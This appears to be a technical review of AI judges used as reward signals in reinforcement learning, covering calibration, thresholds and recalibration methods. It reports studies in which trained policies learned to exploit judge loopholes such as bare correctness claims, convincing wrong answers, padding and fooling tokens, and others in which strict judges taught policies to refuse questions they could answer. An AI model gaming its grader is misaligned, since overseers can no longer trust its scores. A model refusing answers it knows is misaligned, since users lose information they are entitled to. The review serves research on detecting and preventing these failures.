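The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was 0.98, so the answer earned nothing while "I don't know" earned half a point. Good calibration would not have prevented this, because a threshold of 0.98 rejects every answer scored at 0.96, even if 96% of those answers are correct.

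A strict threshold forces a judge to reject many correct answers, however much it knows. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share A, it must reject at least

1 − A/ρ

of the correct ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were correct and the judge accepted 37%, so it had to reject at least 55% of the correct answers. It rejected 56%. The threshold thus determined how many correct answers the judge rejected, and the judge's doubts determined which ones. On the test questions, it would have accepted 86% of Llama's correct answers about present-day states but only 13% of those about former states.

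An alternative is to keep the threshold at 0.5 and raise the reward for "I don't know", which Yue and Vance set to 0.85. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have cancelled the increase in groups where every other response earned the same reward. The judges then caused no extra loss of former-state capitals, but they still rewarded wrong answers. With the Qwen judge, the Qwen policy gave wrong answers to 33% of new questions, compared with 16% when an answer key supplied the reward.

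### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states. The table shows the share of former-state capitals that each policy knew before training but refused to give afterward.

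| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. But each figure averages only two runs, and Llama's refusal rates in the two runs with no rejections were 9% and 54%.

Yue and Vance got a clearer result when they copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when the list rejected them all. In both cases, Llama said "I don't know" to fewer than 10% of the ordinary test questions.

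A developer might well choose this threshold, because with the live Qwen judge it gave Llama nearly the same true reward as the 0.5 threshold, with a third as many wrong answers. But Llama also refused 42% of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with about 5% when the same number of rejections were assigned at random. Across individual runs with the Qwen judge, the share refused ranged from 10% to 68%. With the Gemma judge at the same kind of threshold, Llama refused only 3%.

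The policies also exaggerated differences in how often the judges rejected correct answers. At the strict threshold, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states, which is close to a yes-or-no rule.

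A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rated the same answers as doubtful. With the vote as the reward, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it could name before training, and Llama refused to name 95%.

The problem did not show in the overall figures. Policies trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after random rejections. The judges changed which questions the policies refused, but not how many. The same thing happened with a second category, questions asking which country a place is in. Llama withheld 83% of the answers in this category that it had been sure of and got right, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% with the answer key.

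Yue and Vance suggest a check before training. The developer has the judge score the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counts the rejections for each kind of question. At the strict threshold, these counts predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama later refused, with a rank correlation of 0.65. At the more lenient threshold, where Llama refused far less often, the correlation was only 0.14.

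### What did not spread to new questions

When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy usually memorised that answer for that one question. On training questions, each judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Yue and Vance compared different errors by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

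| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen without any pattern | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejecting the correct answers that a strict judge doubts | 17–27% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A judge's error spreads beyond training if the policy can recognise the error's pattern in a new question or in the form of its own answer. This fits the earlier finding that random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. However, even a consistent mistake does little harm beyond training if it concerns a single answer.

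The policy learned little of what the judge knew, either. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and had it abstain on the questions where the samples agreed least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a scale of 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key earned 0.8 points less true reward than the untrained policy with this rule. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge earned 0.3 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. Yue and Vance also tracked individual questions and found that the graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. The stronger judge's main advantage was that it didn't create the blind spot. No policy trained with it refused to name a capital it had known.

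This led Yue and Vance to try training without a judge. If at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agreed on an answer, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, this scored within 0.2 points of training with the real answer key, and the policies refused to name about one in ten of the former-state capitals they had known. But this method relies on the policy's own calibration. On TriviaQA, another question set, about 29 of Qwen's 32 samples had to agree before the shared answer was right half the time. A cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers and lowered the score by 3.4 points.

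The study covers only short factual answers, and a KL penalty kept the policies close to their starting point. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%, so wrong verdicts can do wider damage when the policy is free to move further. We don't yet know whether the same blind spots appear in open-ended writing.

### Predicting which loophole a policy finds first

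Some judges accept responses that contain no solution at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. A response like this fits any question, so a policy that learns it can use it everywhere. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of these patterns a policy would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is the expected number of rewarded responses with the pattern in each training step:

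exposure = N · p · f

A pattern's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of responses per step, p is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and that the judge accepts 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2. One that makes up 0.3% of responses and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it much more often.

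Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, with judges that could see the reference answer. On its own, the policy produced known patterns for fooling judges in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so a calibration test on its ordinary answers would have missed them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples that included 14 such patterns, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data. They rotated these rates across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how well it fooled the judges.

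They then ran GRPO against seven judges in 36 main runs. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, the policy always exploited the one with the higher exposure first.

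Blocking one loophole often led the policy to exploit another. In four runs, the researchers used a fixed rule to reject one pattern, and the policy exploited a different one. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of these runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern fooled the judge on 30% of problems, but the judge accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the pattern offered almost no advantage.

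The same mechanism explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 60% to 70% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge came from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two common patterns on over 60% of problems.

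Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but once that pattern fills most of a group, another that fools the judge more often can replace it, as happened in several runs. The experiment also used one small policy and patterns that the researchers had planted. Without planting, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. A stronger policy might find patterns that no one has listed.

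### Judges without a reference answer

The judges in that experiment could compare each response with the correct answer. Without a reference, a judge has to rely more on how plausible an answer looks, and a policy can learn to write convincing wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that this weakness persisted even when the judges were stronger, were told to recompute the answer, or were combined. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, but this requires a judge that can solve the problem.

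In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents it has looked up, and a judge can check the answer against them. An answer can pass this check and still be useless, because a refusal makes no claim that could be wrong and a copied sentence can't contradict its source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models trained to be faithful learned both shortcuts. On the two question sets where the models originally made the most errors, Qwen models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty declined to answer 44% to 76% of the time. Llama models copied more text than before. With a penalty for copying, one Qwen model declined 94% to 95% of these questions.

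A policy can also satisfy a check for support by padding its answers with claims that are supported but irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated the training for one method, FactGRPO. The reward rose when the policy added such claims. The trained model did much worse than the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, according to both judges that graded it. But its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 3.4% to 5.2%.

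Small judges can even prefer systems that don't use retrieval. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Qwen3-8B, judging without reference answers, accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers from a model that answered from memory and ranked that model above the systems that used retrieval.

Simple scoring rules have the same weakness. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a program learned to select answers under a rule that accepted any text containing the correct name. It came to prefer long answers that listed several candidates. Under a stricter rule, its score fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while other systems' scores changed by only a few points.

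### Rewards for confident wording

A policy can also earn more reward by sounding certain. This affects the policy's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The judge's calibration is separate and concerns the judge's confidence in its verdicts. A judge could be well calibrated overall and still train the policy to be overconfident if it overrates confident answers and underrates hesitant ones by the same amount.

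In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of better and worse responses, made two copies of each response, and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for the worse responses. When the worse response in a pair had a high score and the better one had a low score, the models also chose the worse response much more often.

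Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies for PPO. PPO-M changes the reward model. It receives further training on copies of each response with high and low confidence, and learns to prefer high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest and computes

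r = r₀ + w · (r₀ − m) · (s − 0.5)

where r₀ is the score without the confidence statement, m a running average of recent scores, s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w a weight, set to 2. Suppose the average score is 1. A response that scores 2 gets 2.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. A response that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. Confidence therefore pays only when the response scores above average.

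The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with some prompts that ask for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

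The harm is clearest in the third row. When training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model judged the result, the policy's confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence that ordinary PPO worsens calibration is weaker than the paper suggests. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the ECE in nine of twelve tests, mainly because it made the model more accurate. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so confidence rose from about 98% to nearly 100%, much less than accuracy did.

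The same calculation suggests that PPO-C lowered average confidence on CommonsenseQA from about 94% to 82%. The AUROC stayed the same, so confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C's formula is also linear in s, unlike the Brier score, so the best policy states full confidence in any response expected to score above average and zero confidence in any other. Because PPO-C depends on the reward model's scores, it also encourages confidence in any wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

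In a more recent experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B directly for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not find the calibration collapse that the title describes.

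Sahoo also recalibrated each model on a separate set of 200 questions. This reduced the sycophantic model's ECE to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a model fine-tuned on correct answers. Sahoo attributes this gap to an effect of the sycophantic training that recalibration couldn't remove, but the original model's ECE was higher than both, at 0.060.

The effect may be small partly because of how Sahoo measured confidence. The test questions contained no planted answers, and Sahoo calculated confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The reward had encouraged agreement and confident wording, so the model's writing could have become more overconfident without those probabilities changing.

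## Recalibrating the judge and checking it during training

A developer can often repair a judge's probabilities before training begins. Most repairs adjust the probabilities to fit a set of responses that people or an answer key have already labeled right or wrong. Averaging the judge's probabilities over different orders of the options needs no labels, so developers usually do it first.

### Averaging over orders

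Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces position bias. For example, if the judge always adds 0.10 to the probability that the first response is better, it might give response A 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when A comes second. The average, 0.70, is free of this bias.

The bias cancels exactly only if it adds a fixed amount to the probability. It may instead add a fixed amount to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the right probability is 0.73, coming first adds 2 to the log-odds, and coming second subtracts 2. The judge then gives 0.95 and 0.27, which average to 0.61. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.73.

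Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how much accuracy a judge loses when this step is skipped. A judge that used the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B lost 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. Their company's own judge, a "decision model", lost at most 0.8 points. It is the same Qwen model with a new output layer trained to choose among listed options.

Averaging doesn't remove biases that are the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer summaries. When Zarei and colleagues let summaries vary in length, the longer one won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. They also let the judges answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion before giving a verdict. Together, these two changes reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. Better consistency doesn't prove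 better judgment, though, because a judge that called every pair equal would never contradict itself.

### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a single number, T:

r = σ(logit(p) / T), where logit(p) is the log-odds

The developer chooses the T that makes the labels most probable. The overconfident judge in the earlier example tripled its log-odds, so it needs a T of 3, which turns 0.95 into 0.73. Any T leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling therefore suits a judge that is overconfident in both directions, but it can't correct one that is too lenient.

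Platt scaling can, because it adds a shift:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

A value of *a* below 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a negative *b* lowers them all. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted *a* and *b* on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. They got *a* = 1.04 and *b* = −0.56 for the decision model, and *a* = 0.72 and *b* = −0.80 for the token probabilities.

| Probability before correction | Decision model, corrected | Token probabilities, corrected |
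|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Both judges were too lenient on these answers, and the token probabilities were also too extreme.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It fits a rising step function to the labels and merges neighbouring scores that are out of order. If verdicts at 0.7 are right 70% of the time and equally many verdicts at 0.8 are right 60% of the time, both become 0.65. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the corrected scores always have the same average as the labels.

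Merging means that two responses that scored 0.7 and 0.8 now earn the same reward, so training no longer favours the higher-scoring one. Recalibration can also bunch scores at the end of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used about 300 expert ratings to correct AI judges that were stricter than the experts. The correction raised the scores, but none could exceed 5, so they ended up closer together. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression can memorise the labels when a judge produces only a few distinct scores, and it recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

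Rescaling also affects which measure of a judge's confidence to start from, because it can correct the values but not the ranking. A developer who plans to rescale should therefore care more about AUROC, which measures the ranking, than about ECE. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade students' science answers. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the share of five votes and 0.24 for token probabilities. On chemistry answers, however, the larger models' token probabilities had a slightly better AUROC than their stated confidence (0.64 against 0.61), despite a worse ECE (0.25 against 0.15). The votes left little to rescale, since all five agreed in 89.5% of cases and any correction gives those verdicts the same probability.

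### Training the judge with a Brier reward

A developer can also train the judge itself to state better probabilities. Li and colleagues did this with GRPO. The judge compares two responses, writes down the probability p that B is better, and earns

R = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the label favours B and 0 if it favours A. The subtracted term is the squared error behind the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. So if people prefer B with probability p*, the best report is p* itself. If p* is 0.7, a judge that reports 0.7 expects a reward of 0.79, and one that reports 1 expects 0.70.

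Other rewards that look reasonable don't have this property. With 1 − |p − y|, the expected reward changes with p at the rate 2p* − 1, which doesn't depend on p, so the judge does best by reporting p = 1 whenever p* is above 0.5, even if p* is only 0.51.

The Brier reward needs just one vote per pair, because the votes average out over many similar pairs. Li and colleagues compared training with this reward on 50,000 pairs with one vote each to supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. Both used 50,000 votes. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 test pairs. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the share of ten votes, and agreement is how often the judge picks the majority's choice.

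| Method | MSE | ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85.5% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved a slightly better ECE than training the whole model with the Brier reward. Training mainly improved the verdicts, which temperature scaling can't change. But for Qwen2.5-7B, the Brier reward raised agreement from 74% to 86% and also lowered the ECE to 0.10, compared with 0.15 for temperature scaling. The logarithmic reward is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and Li and colleagues suspect this made training less stable.

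Training also made the judges less sensitive to order. After training, Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs, up from 65%. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which probably helped.

Since the votes came from Gemini, not people, some of the gain in agreement may come from the judges picking up Gemini's biases. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on PandaLM, where three people had labelled each pair. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But they don't report Gemma's PandaLM score before training, so it isn't clear how much the training improved agreement with people.

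### Corrections that can change the order of responses

Temperature and Platt scaling change the judge's scores but not how it ranks answers, so they help only where training uses the size of the scores and not just their order. If a judge gives a flattering wrong answer 0.8 and a blunt correct one 0.6, the wrong answer still scores higher after scaling.

A correction can reorder responses only if it uses information about them besides the judge's score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found that including response length in its correction improved the ranking. Correcting for length would be a natural fix for Qian's judge, which preferred short essays.

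*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies the idea to many features at once. Its algorithm takes the judge's probability and a numerical summary of how the two responses differ, finds groups of pairs where the judge errs consistently, and corrects each group. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points on five sets of preference data. The existing methods it was compared with, including averaging over orders, did no better on any set. The method also reduced the judge's bias towards longer or shorter answers by about 60% on the typical dataset. Telling the algorithm explicitly which response was longer removed about a third of the remaining bias.

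The method needs far more labels than Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters. It raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on a set of 73,900 comparisons, but only matched the best alternative on the smallest set, which had 709. The study also didn't include training a policy. Correcting for length stops a policy from exploiting length, but the policy could still exploit other features that didn't matter in the labelled responses.

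### A policy trained on a recalibrated judge

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor reported the most direct test so far, which they call RLCDR ("reinforcement learning from calibrated decision rewards"). They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step. The judge received the problem and the response but no reference answer. The reward was the judge's corrected probability that the final answer was right.

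They compared the model without training to four training runs that differed only in the reward: a coin flip, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, the decision model and the answer key. The coin flip is a control, included because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and on two sets of 30 harder problems from the AIME competition.

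| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 |
| Token probabilities | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 |

The decision model beat the coin flip by 4.0 points on MATH500 (95% interval 2.1 to 6.1). Its policy scored about the same as the one trained on the answer key, although the interval for that difference runs from −1.8 to 1.5 points. Both policies also learned to write longer solutions, which suggests that training on the judge's reward led to much the same behaviour as training on the answer key.

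During training, the policy wrote 25,600 responses, which Agnihotri and Kapoor checked against the answer key. The decision model's ECE on these was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the token probabilities in their own run. Its average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the reward should have risen relative to the accuracy.

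Halving the calibration error didn't clearly produce a better policy, however. The decision model led the token probabilities by 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Each condition had only one training run, so the interval doesn't include variation between runs. The better judge also had limited room to help, because in 57% of the groups all eight responses were right or all were wrong, which left no correct answer to rank above a wrong one.

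The experiment doesn't show how much recalibration contributed, because both judges received order averaging and Platt scaling, and no policy was trained on uncorrected scores. For the decision model, Platt scaling mostly shifted the scores down, and GRPO removes much of that kind of shift when it subtracts the group's average. The correction may therefore have made little difference to this policy. The judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy, so the results may not hold when the two are closer in ability. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the judge, which is another reason to want independent replications.

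### Where the recalibration failed

They then trained the policy on only the 1,758 problems it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The reward combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. After 50 steps, MATH500 accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key. A third run, which used the answer key but gave failed attempts partial credit from the judge, reached 75.7%. The differences among the three runs are small enough to be due to chance.

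On these problems, the judge gave responses a 28% chance of being right on average, but only 17% were. It still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The error may come largely from the labelled answers behind the Platt correction. Four other models had written them, and 36% were right. If a judge scores right answers as it did before, and wrong answers too, but right answers become rarer, its correct log-odds change by

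logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy)

Going from 36% to 17% lowers the log-odds by 1.01, so a score of 0.50 should become 0.27. In the main experiment, the policy solved most of its problems, so the same formula predicts that the judge's scores would be too low, and they were. A policy that improves during training therefore makes its judge more underconfident, even if it learns no tricks. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they didn't test this in training.

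### Using a correction on a new task

A September 2026 study by Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections transfer between tasks. They fitted each correction on 24 labelled answers from one of eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and programming, then applied it to another. This gave 1,176 combinations of judge and tasks. The table covers the 448 main combinations, which used eight small judges, and includes corrections fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

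| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, fitted on the old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the target task were more useful than 24 from a different task. But these judges started with an average Brier score of 0.414, and replacing every probability they gave with 0.5 would have lowered it by 0.164. Much of temperature scaling's apparent success may therefore come from moving very inaccurate probabilities towards 0.5.

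A correction fitted on another task can do more harm to a better judge. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another task worsened the Brier score in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the score by an average of 0.052, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. Small samples also pushed the slope a below 0.01 in a fifth of the Platt fits for the main judges. A slope that low gives almost every answer the same probability, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the reward.

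No method can correct a judge on a new task without labels or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example. If a judge gives every answer on the new task the same score, the unlabelled data can't show whether 25% or 75% of the answers are right. Any probability the correction returns is off by at least 0.25 under one of those two possibilities. They also tried adjusting for a change in the share of right answers, which they estimated from the unlabelled scores. This made the Brier score worse in about half the cases, probably because the judges also scored right and wrong answers differently on the new tasks.

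Agnihotri and Kapoor had more success transferring their Platt correction from mathematics to four other benchmarks. The table gives the ECE for 1,024 answers from each.

| Benchmark | Decision model, uncorrected | With the mathematics correction | Token probabilities, uncorrected | With the mathematics correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
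| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction helped the decision model on every benchmark, but it made the token probabilities worse on all four new ones, so whether it works depends on the judge as well as the task. Code remained difficult. Of the programs that the uncorrected decision model gave more than a 90% chance of being right, only 74% passed the tests, perhaps because the judge reads code without running it. With 100 labels from the programming benchmark, the ECE fell to 0.090. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), another study of judge calibration, lists finding a single correction that works across tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

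### Choosing which responses to label

Calibration can also drift when the task stays the same but the policy changes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) applied a fixed scoring model to the responses that several policies wrote during training. In the healthy runs, the scoring model's AUROC stayed flat, but the best threshold for separating good responses from bad ones moved between 0.33 and 0.64. A developer who had set the threshold before training would have accepted too many bad responses at some stages or rejected too many good ones at others.

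Developers can label new responses at intervals during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this with a policy that proposes experiments and a second model that predicts how well they will work. Training runs in segments, and the reward stays fixed within each one. Between segments, the system runs some of the policy's highest-rated proposals and gives the results to the predicting model as examples. This concentrates the checks on the responses that training is about to reinforce.

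A developer who can collect only one round of labels, before training, has more trouble choosing which responses to label. Responses from the starting policy are easy to collect, but they may not reveal the judge's errors that the policy will later exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small policy that wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another language model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the policy then trained with DPO on the revised judge's verdicts.

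| | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on "envelope" notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

When 1.6% of the starting policy's notes have this fault, eight random notes have only a 12% chance of including at least one. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead propose "envelope" sampling, which weights each response by its highest probability under any policy that training could produce if the true reward were reasonably close to the judge's. In practice, the developer trains a trial policy on the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps a larger share of its rarer responses.

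Their theory shows why coverage matters. Let C be the largest factor by which any of those policies makes a response more likely than the labelling sample does, and V the variance of the judge's remaining errors on that sample. In the notation used here, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

C · V / (2β)

If a sample misses a response that training would make common, C is very large, so a small measured error guarantees little. Envelope sampling minimises C. A small β loosens the bound, which fits the earlier finding that stronger optimisation makes a judge's errors more harmful.

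In a second test, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but optimising for a judge that rewarded agreeing with the user would have raised its error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels lowered it to 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated these policies exactly instead of training them, and each question had only two possible answers. In the clinical test, GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians, so neither test shows how well the method works with human experts.

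Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits can make it harder to fool but still leave it vulnerable to others. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, fine-tuning judges on tokens known to fool them cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search still found tokens that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

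### Estimating the policy's true success rate

Labels can also show whether the policy is really improving. The simplest method is to label a random sample of its current responses and measure how much higher or lower the labels are than the judge's scores on average. Adding this difference to the judge's average score over all responses gives an estimate of the true average reward. In the RLCDR experiment, the decision model's Brier score of 0.077 implies a typical error of 0.28 per response, so 100 labels would give the true average to within about five points. Without the judge's scores, the estimate from 100 labels would be within about nine points if the true accuracy were near 70%.

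If new labels are too expensive, older ones can correct the average for a judge that only accepts or rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true share of right answers is θ, the judge accepts

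sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 66% of answers. The share that are actually right is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 60%. The same judge would accept 54% of answers if 40% were right and 78% if 80% were right, so it overstates the accuracy of a weak policy, understates that of a strong one, and makes progress look smaller than it is.

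The correction adds uncertainty because the developer must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With 100 right and 100 wrong labelled answers, the estimate of 60% has a margin of about eight points. Labelling 200 random responses and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about seven points. If half the answers are right and the two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected average to be more precise than labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on labels alone.

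The correction also lets a developer use the same labels throughout training. It remains valid as the policy gets more answers right, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. But reward hacking changes them. Suppose the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 60% of the time instead of 30%, and half its answers are still right. The judge now accepts 75% of answers, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimate that 75% are right instead of 50%. The developer could detect this mistake only with labels on current responses.

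Even with the right rates, the formula corrects only the average reward, not individual rewards. Applying it to each verdict turns an acceptance into about 1.17 and a rejection into −0.5. GRPO with division by the standard deviation cancels this change, so the policy's updates stay the same. A wrong answer that the judge accepted still gets the same reward as a correct answer it accepted.

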